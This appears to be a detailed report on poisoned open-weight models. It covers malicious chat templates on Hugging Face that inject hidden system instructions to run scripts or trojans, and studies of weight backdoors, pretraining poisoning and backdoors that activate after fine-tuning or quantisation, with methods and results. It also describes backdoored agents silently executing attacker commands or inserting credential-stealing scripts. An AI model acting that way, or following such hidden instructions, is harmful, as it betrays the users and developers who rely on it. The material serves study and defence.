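Both accounts advertised their models as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning that someone had removed the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the hub had more than 6,500 such models in July. These models often come from someone other than the original developer, as KIberblick points out, so people looking for one expect to download it from a stranger.

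### Instructions the user never sees

A language model receives a conversation as a single text. Before each reply, the program running the model passes the messages to the chat template, which joins them and marks who wrote each one. It also adds the system prompt, the instructions that tell the model how to behave. The chat window shows only the messages, so if the template adds a sentence, the model receives it but the user doesn't see it. Models are trained to give system instructions priority, and the text they receive doesn't show whether an instruction came from the application's developer or from an altered template.

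A template can also contain conditions, which legitimate models need for features such as using tools. timdedid's models were three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model. Their template checked whether the user's message contained a phrase common in ordinary questions and, if it did, inserted a fake system instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. The attack could work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not obtain the script, so its purpose is unknown.

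Mir2k's templates told the model to begin every reply with a command for the user to run. Mir2k had hidden a trojan (a program that gives an attacker control of a computer) inside the model file, and the command started it. The trojan could steal passwords saved in browsers, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle. Loading the model or chatting with it did no harm unless the user ran the command. 自由時報's *本地AI模型暗藏木馬！Hugging Face驚見5個惡意GGUF模型、下載逾2400次* (2026) notes that nobody knows how many users were infected.

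### Data that no program reads

Mir2k put the trojan at the end of the GGUF files, after the weights, in a part that loading programs do not read. A table near the start of each file lists where each block of weights is. Suppose that, going by the table, the last block ends at 5,000 megabytes, but the file is 5,011 megabytes long. The extra 11 megabytes, about the size of Mir2k's trojan, do not affect the model.

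Comparing the two lengths would reveal the hidden data and requires only the header and the file size. The safetensors loader makes this comparison and rejects any file with leftover data. Local Model Watch reports that Malspark wants hubs and GGUF programs to reject these files too. Rejecting them would have stopped Mir2k's trojan but not the poisoned templates. Safetensors models also come with a chat template, in a separate file that an attacker can alter in the same way.

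The comparison would not find everything either. In the lab, Düzgün also hid data in a GGUF file's padding and in blocks of weights that the model multiplies by zero.

### From upload to removal

| Date in November 2026 | Event | Total downloads |
|---|---|---|
| 21 and 22 | timdedid uploads three models | |
| 22 and 24 | Mir2k uploads two models with clean templates | |
| 26 | Mir2k changes both templates twice, about nine hours apart; Düzgün scans the hub | 1,502 |
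| 27 | Düzgün publishes the report, with all five models still online | 2,428 |
| 28 | Faisal reports that Hugging Face has disabled all five | 2,807 |

A user who inspected Mir2k's templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong. Hugging Face scans files again at each commit, but a clean result for one version is no evidence about the next. Pinning the download to an earlier version would have kept out the new template. That version's file would still have contained the trojan, as ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes, but without the template's instruction to start it.

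Nearly all of the 926 downloads between the scan and the next day's count were of Mir2k's models, so many users probably received the altered templates. Some downloads after the report came out may have been by people investigating it.

Mir2k had also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected other developers to release. These repositories may have been preparation for further attacks, but they contained nothing for a scanner to examine.

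### What the hub's scanners showed

Faisal reports that no antivirus engine or pickle scanner flagged the live files when Düzgün tested them. Faisal does not say whether these tests included the hub's own scans, so it is unclear whether visitors to the five repositories saw any warnings.

An antivirus program would have had difficulty detecting the trojan in Mir2k's files in any case. One file contained it in plain form, followed by about half a megabyte of filler, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. The other contained a compressed copy with no recognisable signature.

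The hub's virus scan may not have read the larger files. KIberblick reports that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, the scan covers only files under 2 GB, and a user asking about *ClamAV* on the company's forum described the same limit in that program. But a copy of the documentation from July 2026 mentions no limit and says that Hugging Face scans every file. One of Mir2k's models had about nine billion weights, which would take up about 2.25 GB even at two bits per weight.

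*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about the templates. The researchers uploaded several GGUF models with altered templates to Hugging Face. The models passed the hub's virus scan, its check for unsafe loading code, and the scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. The researchers published a screenshot of one model's completed scan, which showed no warnings, and removed all the models afterwards. They do not list VirusTotal among the scanners.

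Some scanners check templates for a different danger. JFrog looks for templates that could run Python code on the user's computer, and says the only publicly known case depends on old versions of one library, llama-cpp-python. Palo Alto Networks, which now owns Protect AI, describes a similar check. A template can add hidden instructions without any such code.

Hugging Face had known about this kind of attack for more than a year. Fogel (2025) demonstrated it for Pillar Security in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, using a version of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini whose template added malicious instructions only when someone asked for a web page. Fogel also found that the hub's website displayed only the template from the first GGUF file in a repository. Repositories often contain several versions of a model at different levels of compression, so an attacker could put a clean template in the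 first file and a malicious one in the others.

Pillar Security reported the issue to Hugging Face in June 2025. A week later, Hugging Face replied that this was a matter of how its site displayed templates and not a vulnerability. It planned no immediate change. LM Studio, a popular program for running GGUF models, responded that users were responsible for choosing models they trusted.

### Laboratory tests

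Fogel and colleagues measured how reliably models follow instructions in an altered template. They tested 18 models from seven families, with one billion to 72 billion weights. In one experiment, they used the template to instruct the model to give plausible but wrong answers whenever the user added a phrase asking for precision. Llama-3.1-8B, which normally named Canberra as Australia's capital, then answered Sydney. In a second experiment, they used the template to instruct the model to include an attacker's link in its reply.

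| Average across the models | Clean template, no trigger | Altered template, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to factual questions | 89.6% | 14.8% |
| Replies with the link in plain view | 0% | 90% |
| Replies with the link hidden in a comment | 0% | 81% |
| Replies with the link in encoded form | 0% | 67% |

The altered templates made little difference to accuracy without the trigger. When the trigger was present, accuracy varied a good deal between models. Llama-3.1-70B answered only 0.2% of the questions correctly, while Qwen3-4B still answered 67.6% correctly. Larger Llama models followed the hidden instruction more faithfully than smaller ones.

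The researchers repeated the tests with three of the 18 models on four inference engines, the programs that run models. The success rates changed by less than five percentage points on average, which is unsurprising because each engine applies the template before running the model.

Other tests resembled timdedid's attack on agents. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks, the altered template made Mistral-8B carry out the attacker's task in 61% of attempts and GPT-OSS-20B in 69%. Qwen3-8B did so in 19%, mostly because it focused on the user's task or ran out of room for its reasoning. The researchers did not test the smaller Qwen3 model that timdedid used, so the attack's success rate on that model could be quite different. A defence that marks outside text as untrusted made no measurable difference, because the hidden instruction was part of the system prompt.

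### Which copies keep the template

On 29 November, a day after Faisal reported the removals, KIberblick found one of timdedid's models still available from Ollama, a separate service for downloading and running models. It had 173 downloads, and its checksum matched that of the malicious file on Hugging Face, so it contained the same template. NobodyWho explains that Ollama packages can also include their own templates, so the matching file does not by itself prove that Ollama would apply the malicious one. However, Faisal reports that the trap in the Ollama copy was intact.

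Converted and quantised copies usually inherit the template too. The conversion software from llama.cpp, the project behind GGUF, copies a model's chat templates into the new file. A tool described in gguf-clone's *Create optimized quants by using similar GGUFs as templates* can copy the template from one GGUF file to another. If a popular original had a malicious template, volunteers could therefore spread it without noticing, and correcting the original would not correct their copies. In *Update chat template*, for example, CISCai had to ask the publisher of one converted model to update its template.

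Conversion would probably remove Mir2k's trojan. A program that reads a GGUF file and writes a new one normally copies the weights and settings listed at the start, which include the template, and leaves out anything added after the end of the model data. The new model would still output the instruction to run the command, but its file would no longer contain the trojan.

Fine-tuned models usually also keep the template, but developers were unlikely to fine-tune these five because they normally start from the original weights rather than a compressed GGUF version. KIberblick and Faisal mention only one copy, the one on Ollama.

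An altered template can also harm people who never download the model. Fogel and colleagues put one in a model that ran a coding agent called OpenHands. When a developer asked the agent to prepare an application for release, it added the attacker's script to the application's web page without mentioning it. When anyone opened the application, the script ran in their browser and sent their login details to the attacker's server.

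### Comparing templates and rebuilding files

Templates are much easier to check than weights because they are readable text. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files and shows every line that differs. Their malicious additions were fewer than ten lines long, easy to miss in a template of several hundred lines but obvious when compared with the original developer's version. The comparison has to use the downloaded file because Hugging Face's API returns the template from only one of a repository's GGUF files, according to a warning in the *Chat Template Editor*.

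Differences between templates can be harmless. Companies often add their own instructions or safety rules, and publishers of converted models correct mistakes. Fogel and colleagues thought that flagging every difference across a hub would raise too many false alarms. They suggested searching instead for suspicious combinations, such as checking the user's words and then adding a system instruction, but acknowledged that an attacker could disguise these.

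Reading every template might be practical. In April 2026, about 180,000 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face had only 3,130 distinct templates, because most publishers reuse a standard one. A hub could approve each template once and hold back any file with a new one until someone had read it. Pillar Security counted about 2,600 distinct templates in January, so at that rate of growth reviewers would have fewer than 200 new ones to read each month.

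Users can already protect themselves by supplying a template they have checked, since both llama.cpp and Ollama let them override the one in the file. They can also rebuild the file with Malspark's free tool, gguf-radar, which writes a new GGUF file with a clean template and the same weights, and leaves out data the model does not use. KIberblick had not tested the tool, which was two days old, and advised readers to inspect its code before using it. Rebuilding the file would not remove a backdoor in the weights.

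### Why there may be more than five

Five is a minimum, because the scan covered only public repositories on a single day. It could not find models that their owners had already deleted or had not yet altered. A scan on 25 November, for example, would have found Mir2k's templates still clean. The scan could also have missed templates that attackers had disguised well enough.

An earlier audit, *Canary*, reported 24 malicious templates in about 185,000 GGUF models on the hub. Part of the difference may be due to research samples, which Düzgün excluded, or to models that had disappeared by November.

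## Backdoors in the weights that survive fine-tuning

Replacing a model's chat template does not remove a backdoor in its weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights and sometimes removes the backdoor as a side effect. In several experiments, however, much of the backdoor survived, and the fine-tuned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) showed that backdoors in the weights of pre-trained language models can survive fine-tuning. The 2022 study's conclusion that attacks could affect downstream models relied on this work on poisoned weights.

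### The 2020 attack on BERT

The researchers altered the weights of BERT, a language model from Google, then fine-tuned it on clean data, as an unsuspecting user would. They did this for three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, recognising toxic comments and recognising spam. The triggers were a few rare letter combinations, meant to make the model call a bad review positive, a toxic comment harmless or a spam message genuine.

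In some tests the attacker had the same data as the user, which is plausible when the user uses a public dataset. In others the attacker had only similar data, such as reviews from a different website.

| Task | ASR, attacker has the user's data | ASR, attacker has similar data | Score of a clean model | Score of the backdoored model (user's data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 100% | 92.9 | 92.3 |
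| Toxic comments | 100% | 96.7% to 100% | 80.2 | 79.3 |
| Spam | 57.8% | 60.5% | 99.0 | 98.8 |

Film reviews are scored by accuracy and the other two tasks by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms. Spam was the hardest to attack, probably because spam messages contain such obvious signs. When the attacker had only similar data, the backdoored spam filter scored 68.8, low enough that a user would notice.

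The attack also worked with the names of five technology companies as triggers. A company could in principle publish a model that rates any review mentioning the company's name as positive, even after someone else has fine-tuned the model.

A simpler attack, which trained the model on triggered examples without accounting for later fine-tuning, was less reliable. In one test with similar data, its attack success rate (ASR) was 14.5% and the model's accuracy fell to 83.1%.

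### What one training step does to a backdoor

The loss is the measure of error that training reduces. Let L_FT be the loss on the user's task and L_P the loss on the backdoor task, where the target output is the one the attacker wants. A low L_P therefore means a strong backdoor.

The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, lists how quickly the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. A training step on the user's task moves the weights in the opposite direction to ∇L_FT, by an amount that depends on the learning rate, η. Kurita and colleagues pointed out that this step also changes the backdoor loss:

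change in L_P ≈ −η ∇L_P · ∇L_FT

To calculate the product, multiply the two gradients' entries for each weight and add up the results. Suppose a model has only two weights, the learning rate is 0.01, L_P is 0.20 and ∇L_P is (3, 1). The effect of one step then depends on the user's data:

| ∇L_FT | Product | L_P after the step | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 1) | −6 + 1 = −5 | 0.25 | Fades |
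| (1, −3) | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0.20 | Stays |
| (2, −1) | 6 − 1 = 5 | 0.15 | Strengthens |

Fine-tuning on ordinary data often does little to weaken a backdoor, because the data rarely contains the trigger. A language model has a separate list of numbers for each word or word fragment it knows. If the trigger is a rare word, it hardly ever appears in the user's examples, so the gradient for its numbers is close to zero and they barely change. A common word such as "the" would make a poor trigger, because it would set off the backdoor constantly and fine-tuning would probably overwrite its link to the attacker's output.

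The formula describes one small step, but fine-tuning takes thousands, and the gradients change along the way. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested how well the starting values predict the outcome. They made variants of a backdoored coding model and gave them all the same clean fine-tuning. Among variants with a product near zero, the weakest backdoors kept an ASR of 23% and the strongest up to 95%. Among backdoors of similar strength, those with a higher product generally survived better. The researchers could not vary strength and product entirely separately, so they do not know how much each contributes.

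An attacker can also use this relationship to help a backdoor survive fine-tuning. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) and *BadCLIP++* (2026) both argue mathematically that a backdoor can keep working through clean fine-tuning if its gradient aligns with that of the user's task. The argument in *BadCLIP++*, which concerns models that match images with text, also requires a small learning rate.

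### Poison in the pre-training data

The publisher of a backdoored model may not be the attacker, because developers pre-train language models on public web text, where anyone can plant documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 planted documents were enough to make models with 600 million to 13 billion weights produce gibberish after a trigger. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and described earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

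Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, included that later training. They pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the text. The backdoor was meant to make an AI agent download and run an attacker's program. The researchers then trained each model on clean data in three stages:

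1. Supervised fine-tuning used more than 140,000 examples of good answers, many of them about operating a computer by typed commands.
2. Preference training used 9,369 pairs of answers to teach the model to favour the safer one.
3. Reinforcement training gave the model 200 command-line tasks and rewarded it for completing them.

The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare character string, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's own request without further action by the attacker.

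Each test used about 1,000 triggered requests. The main measure counted a request as a success for the attacker if the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries. The researchers also reported the average for a single try, which is closer to the usual meaning of ASR. The largest model had these results:

| After this stage | Company path, 32 tries | Company path, single try | Rare string, 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
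|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 30.2% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 48.7% | 13.1% | 2.2% |
| Preference training | 91.3% | 48.3% | 13.8% | 2.3% |
| Reinforcement training | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Clean supervised fine-tuning made the backdoor much more effective. The raw model had not yet learned the conversation format that the agent uses. Fine-tuning taught it the format, so it could then act on the association it had learned in pre-training. The other two stages made little difference.

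With the rare string, at least one of 32 tries succeeded only 10.5% of the time. If every try had an independent 1.8% chance of success, that figure would be about 44%, so the successes must have clustered on certain requests.

Larger models were more vulnerable. After all the training, the 32-try rate for the company path was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. The middle figure is only a rough guide because it averages three training runs that ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The researchers expect commercial models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable, but could not afford to test this.

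How the poisoned documents were written mattered even more than model size. The results above are for documents that described the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose. When the documents were sample conversations instead, the largest model's final 32-try success rates were only 3.2% for the company path and 0.0% for the rare string. Using less poison also sharply weakened the attack. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents (0.0005% of the text), the rare string succeeded on 1.4% of requests within 32 tries.

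A hub's verified badge offers no protection when the organisation behind a model is who it claims to be but doesn't know about the backdoor.

### A backdoor triggered by length

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor triggered by the length of the input. A language model needs information about the positions of words to keep track of their order, and it can learn to use that information to behave differently once a text passes a certain length. One version of the backdoor made the model reveal its system prompt, which may contain a company's confidential instructions. Since a conversation grows with every message, an ordinary user could set off such a backdoor by accident.

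To test whether the backdoor would survive fine-tuning, the researchers used programming data to plant the system-prompt version in a model, then fine-tuned the model on the unrelated task of sorting news articles by topic. Before this fine-tuning, the model revealed the prompt in every test slightly above the chosen length. Afterwards, the ASR was about 40%. The model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean original. The researchers tried only one downstream task here, and others could give quite different results.

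The explanation based on rare triggers fits length less well, because many ordinary texts are long. In a separate test, the researchers mixed clean examples of the triggering length into the data they used to plant a backdoor. When the backdoor required one exact length, its ASR fell from 96.9% with 20 such examples to 78.1% with 100. When any length above a threshold triggered it, the ASR was still 94.9% with 100 examples. Clean examples that contain the trigger can therefore weaken a backdoor, but a small number may not be enough.

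### When clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor

Clean fine-tuning can also remove most of a backdoor. Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three coding models, so that a certain comment in a program made the agent send a file of secret credentials to an attacker. Acting as the developer, they then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 records of successfully completed tasks before applying reinforcement training. They also tested a version of the backdoor designed, without the developer's data, to withstand fine-tuning. The ordinary backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) was 100% at the start.

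| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement | Prepared backdoor, after fine-tuning | Prepared backdoor, after reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion weights | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion weights | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Reinforcement training left nearly all of the remaining backdoor in place. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Malice in Agentland* that this training improved agents' ordinary work without removing a backdoor.

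These percentages depend a good deal on the set-up. When Zhan and colleagues divided their data differently, the ordinary backdoor kept an ASR of 49% in the smallest model and 40% in the mid-sized one after the same fine-tuning.

A higher learning rate makes each training step larger and can damage the backdoor more. When Kurita and colleagues multiplied the learning rate by 2.5 for film reviews, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 65%, and accuracy fell from 92.3% to 90.1%. For toxic comments, the ASR was still 100% at the higher rate when the attacker had the user's data.

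More training helps, but repeating the same data may not help much. Another 3,100 steps on the original 5,000 records lowered the ASR of Zhan and colleagues' middle model only from 20% to 17%. Continuing with 4,871 records the model had not seen lowered it to 2%. The new records came from unsuccessful attempts at tasks, and this run was longer than the one they compared it with, so the fresh data may not fully explain the drop. Souly and colleagues also found that further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they mixed the poisoned examples into the training data.

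Whether a backdoor survives probably also depends on which layers the developer trains. Frozen layers keep whatever the attacker put there, and in *BadNets* the user retrained only part of the model. But Kurita and colleagues retrained every weight in BERT, and the backdoor still survived. An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, although it can still change how the model responds to the trigger.

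The similarity between the attacker's data and the user's has a less predictable effect. With a higher learning rate and smaller batches, the film-review backdoor had an ASR of 63.1% if the attacker had used the same data as the user, and 50.0% to 55.8% if the attacker had used reviews from elsewhere. This suggests that unrelated fine-tuning should remove more of a backdoor, but about 40% of the length backdoor survived an unrelated task, while the ordinary coding backdoor fell to 20% or less after more coding. The experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of similarity, but a developer cannot assume that fine-tuning on a very different task will remove a backdoor.

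Developers can fine-tune a model specifically to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, did this by planting a second backdoor with a known trigger and then training the model to ignore that trigger. In 115 experiments on a model with eight billion weights, planting the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the original backdoors. The others persisted, weakened or began to produce the second backdoor's behaviour. Training the model to ignore the known trigger reduced the original backdoor's attack success rate to below 5% in 35 of 40 cases.

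This result is promising, but the researchers had not prepared these original backdoors to withstand fine-tuning. Simply planting two to four of them at once made them more resistant, and the first step erased only about 36%.

Cleaning a model can also damage its other abilities. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), clean fine-tuning of a backdoored image model reduced its accuracy on a separate set of photographs from 63.8% to 52.4%. A developer who chose a pre-trained model for its broad knowledge might not accept that loss without knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

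### Why accuracy tests and file scanners miss these backdoors

A backdoored model can score as well as a clean one when the trigger is absent. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on five general tests after pre-training, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After later training, the poisoned models produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of tries without the trigger.

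A clumsy attack can still show up in ordinary tests. Zhan and colleagues' largest model solved 101 of 300 programming tasks before they planted the backdoor and 20 afterwards. But a developer would notice the drop only if the model card gave a reliable score for the clean original.

File scanners look for malicious code, so they miss a backdoor in the weights. Converting the file to safetensors doesn't remove the backdoor, because it copies the altered weights unchanged. Tests can also miss a backdoor if they are run in the wrong setting. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, JFrog, 2026) demonstrated that a model can look harmless in plain chat and misbehave once it has tools.

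Developers have a better chance of finding a backdoor if they test the model under realistic conditions. Wen and colleagues suggest giving it similar inputs of different lengths and looking for sudden changes in behaviour, which could expose their backdoor but not one with a different trigger. For agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to limit the damage than to rely on clean training data. Their suggestions include isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and requiring a person to approve risky commands. Developers can take these precautions without knowing the trigger, but each one who builds on the model has to take them.

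## Backdoors that switch on after fine-tuning or compression

Most backdoors already work when the attacker publishes the model, so anyone who knew the trigger could find them by testing the download. Others stay inactive, even when the input contains the trigger, until the user fine-tunes or compresses the model.

The backdoor activates when the user fine-tunes or compresses the model, so the attacker needs no further access to it. A developer who tests the download thoroughly and then fine-tunes it has not tested the model that goes into the product. A hub that tested every upload would have the same problem.

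### How Poison-then-Hide works

Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, planted a backdoor of this kind in pre-trained image models. In their main experiment, a user downloads a model trained on everyday photographs and fine-tunes it to sort satellite images into 45 categories. The trigger is a faint pattern added to an image, and the attacker wants the model to label any image with the pattern as a parking lot. The attack has three stages:

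1. The attacker fine-tunes several copies of a clean model on satellite images, to imitate what the user will do. The attacker then searches for a pattern that makes these copies answer "parking lot" but does not have this effect on the original.
2. The attacker trains the original to sort satellite images correctly and, at the same time, to answer "parking lot" whenever the pattern appears. This training also keeps the model close to its earlier state, so it still recognises everyday photographs.
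3. The attacker trains the model to stop responding to the pattern, then publishes it.

When the user fine-tunes the published model on clean satellite images, the model responds to the pattern again. The researchers have not established exactly why, but they found that the backdoor returned more strongly in models that had learned the real task well in the second stage. They suggest that in these models the backdoor and the task rely on the same image features, so fine-tuning cannot easily erase the backdoor while teaching the task.

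The attacker doesn't need the user's images or any control over the fine-tuning, but has to guess the kind of task and at least one of its categories. To attack a model for detecting pneumonia, for example, an attacker could collect chest X-rays from a public source. Li, Wang and colleagues thought an attacker could rarely be expected to have data like the user's, so they designed another attack, Dormant Backdoor, to work without it.

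### From almost no effect to 87%

| Model and task | ASR at release | ASR after fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, satellite images | 0.01% | 87.1% | 92.9% |
| CLIP, satellite images | 6.1% | 60.4% | 95.1% |
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 7.2% | 54.1% | 97.4% |
| CLIP, tissue samples | 12.9% | 73.3% | 99.3% |
| ResNet-50, tissue samples | 57.6% | 97.8% | 99.2% |

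Four earlier attacks reached at most 22.4% on the first task. The published ResNet-50 model sorted only 2.1% of satellite images correctly, about the same as guessing. This would not surprise a user, who expects to teach the model this task, so testing it on satellite images before fine-tuning would reveal very little.

For the tissue samples, the attacker's target answer was "no tumour", which is correct for about half of them, and the ASR counts those as successes. Random guessing would therefore score about 50%, so the 57.6% at release is not clear evidence that the backdoor was already active.

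The attack also worked when the attacker and the user took their satellite images from different collections. The ASR for ResNet-50 was then 94.1%, or 87.5% on a stricter measure that counts only images the pattern switched from another category to "parking lot".

The attack failed when the user's images looked too different from the attacker's. The attacker prepared one model with photographs of house numbers, and the user fine-tuned it on handwritten digits. Both sets had the same ten categories, but the attack's success on the stricter measure fell from 45.2% to 0.04%. The model read 99.4% of the handwritten digits correctly, so it had learned its task but lost the backdoor.

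Fine-tuning can also remove the backdoor if the user's data includes the images that the attacker poisoned, with their correct labels. This overlap could occur if both used the same public dataset. With three quarters of those images in the user's data, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 7.2%, and with all of them it was zero. Having far more data of the same kind did not help. The ASR was still 55.3% when the user had about 200 times as many images as the attacker. In a single test with an adapter, the ASR was 55.0%.

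### How the defences did

Jin and colleagues tested seven defences. Two of them, Neural Cleanse and DECREE, detect backdoors by searching for an input that easily forces a model into one output. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the five released ResNet-50 models and one of the five fine-tuned ones. For that model, "parking lot" was not among the five categories it ranked as most suspicious. DECREE flagged none of the ten. Neither tool raised a false alarm on ten clean models.

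Other defences try to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger. Fine-Pruning switches off parts of the model that are rarely active on ordinary images. MIMIC retrains the suspect model to imitate a clean one.

| Treatment of ResNet-50 | ASR immediately afterwards | ASR after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning, released model | 0.2% | 60.5% |
| Fine-Pruning, fine-tuned model | 20.1% | 47.6% |
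| MIMIC with a clean reference, released model | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| MIMIC with a clean reference, fine-tuned model | 0.3% | 6.7% |

Pruning the fine-tuned model lowered its accuracy from 92.9% to 61.7%. A developer would probably then train it further, and doing so restored the accuracy but also much of the backdoor.

MIMIC did better, but it needs a similar model known to be clean as a reference, and a developer who had one would have little reason to use the suspect model. With a pruned copy of the suspect model as the reference instead, the attack success rate (ASR) rose to 47.5% for the released model and 25.1% for the fine-tuned one after further training.

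Two newer defences were no better. MARTINI reconstructs likely triggers and trains the model to ignore them, but the attack still succeeded 81.5% of the time after fine-tuning on clean data. DeDe, which tries to filter out images containing triggers, also rejected 79% to 89% of ordinary images.

CLIP-Inspector was the exception, flagging all five altered CLIP models. Its repair lowered the attack success rate to 2.2% while leaving accuracy at 95.1%. However, it works only on CLIP, and the paper does not report how often it flags clean models.

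### Language models that change when users fine-tune them

*Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, May 2025) describes a similar attack on language models. While preparing the model, the attacker repeatedly makes a temporary copy, fine-tunes it briefly and measures whether it misbehaves, then adjusts the original so that future copies will misbehave more while the original still answers normally. Adding random noise to the weights during this process helps the attack work with kinds of fine-tuning that the attacker did not imitate.

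No special phrase is necessary here, because the fine-tuning is itself the trigger. The ASR is therefore the share of all test requests on which the fine-tuned model does what the attacker wanted. The final version of the paper, *Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2026), reports these results for two of the attacks, one that inserts a brand name into replies and one that makes a model answer harmful requests:

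| User's fine-tuning data | Brand name, Llama-3.2-1B | Brand name, Phi-2 | Harmful answers, altered Llama-3.2-3B | Harmful answers, unaltered Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model as published) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| General instructions | 0.1% | 0.6% | 55.5% | 11.0% |
| Programming | 11.3% | 47.2% | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| Mathematics | 27.5% | 65.3% | 94.7% | 24.2% |
| Medical questions | 48.3% | 43.8% | 92.1% | 22.5% |

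The last column matters because ordinary fine-tuning also weakens a model's safety training. The attack weakened it much more, but a developer who saw more harmful answers after fine-tuning might blame the fine-tuning alone.

Fine-tuning on general instructions did not activate the brand-name attack, probably because that data contains normal answers to the same kinds of question. A third attack made models refuse at most 25.2% of harmless requests in the main tests, probably for a similar reason. But when the researchers varied how strongly the attacker's training kept Phi-2 close to the original model, refusals under one setting rose from 5.0% before fine-tuning on mathematics to 83.4% afterwards.

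The researchers also made a version triggered by a keyword. After fine-tuning, the model included the brand name in 40.1% to 68.1% of replies when the keyword was present and in at most 0.4% when it was absent.

An altered model can outperform the original at something users want. One altered version scored 48% on a test of Galician, a language most models handle poorly, while the original scored 42%. After fine-tuning on medical questions, the altered version inserted the brand name into 92.3% of its replies.

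### Settings that weakened the attack

Gloaguen and colleagues describe the attack as robust to the user's choices, but their own figures suggest that it depends on them heavily. They repeated the brand-name attack on Llama-3.2-1B with different settings, changing one at a time and averaging five runs:

| Change to the user's fine-tuning | Medical questions | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
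| None | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
| Five times as many steps | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| Learning rate increases gradually at the start | 18.8% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| Adapter instead of full fine-tuning | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Learning rate divided by five | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| Learning rate doubled | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Adafactor, a different training algorithm | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| SGD, a simpler training algorithm | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

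This attack would often have achieved little against the many developers who use adapters. But an attacker who publishes a popular model doesn't need to succeed against every user, and could prepare the model for adapters instead. The researchers tested only models with up to three billion weights, because preparing larger ones would have cost too much.

### Two models that compress to the same one

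Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits, rounding it to the nearest point on a grid. On a grid with steps of 0.2, every weight between 0.3 and 0.5 becomes 0.4, so two different models can compress to the same one.

Differences this small can add up to change a model's behaviour. Suppose a model adds up 100 weights and refuses a harmful request only if the total is above 45. An attacker starts with every weight at 0.31, so the total is 31 and the model complies. Compression changes every weight to 0.4, so the total becomes 40 and the compressed model also complies. The attacker then raises every weight in the original model to 0.49 and publishes it. The published model refuses because its total is 49. When a user compresses it, every weight becomes 0.4 again and the model complies.

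Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) did this with real language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*. They trained a model to misbehave, calculated how far each weight could move without changing its compressed value, and then trained the model to behave well while keeping the weights within those limits. They targeted three compression methods available in the Transformers library, one using eight bits per weight and two using four.

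In one experiment, they made models write insecure code after compression. The table gives the percentage of code samples without the security flaws they tested for, which were of four kinds:

| Model | Original | Altered, as published | Altered, 8-bit | Altered, 4-bit (two methods) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1b | 64.1% | 79.8% | 23.5% | 25.7% and 26.6% |
| StarCoder-3b | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% | 7.2% and 5.6% |
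| StarCoder-7b | 78.1% | 77.1% | 12.7% | 19.3% and 16.1% |
| Phi-2 | 78.2% | 98.0% | 18.5% | 17.9% and 22.2% |

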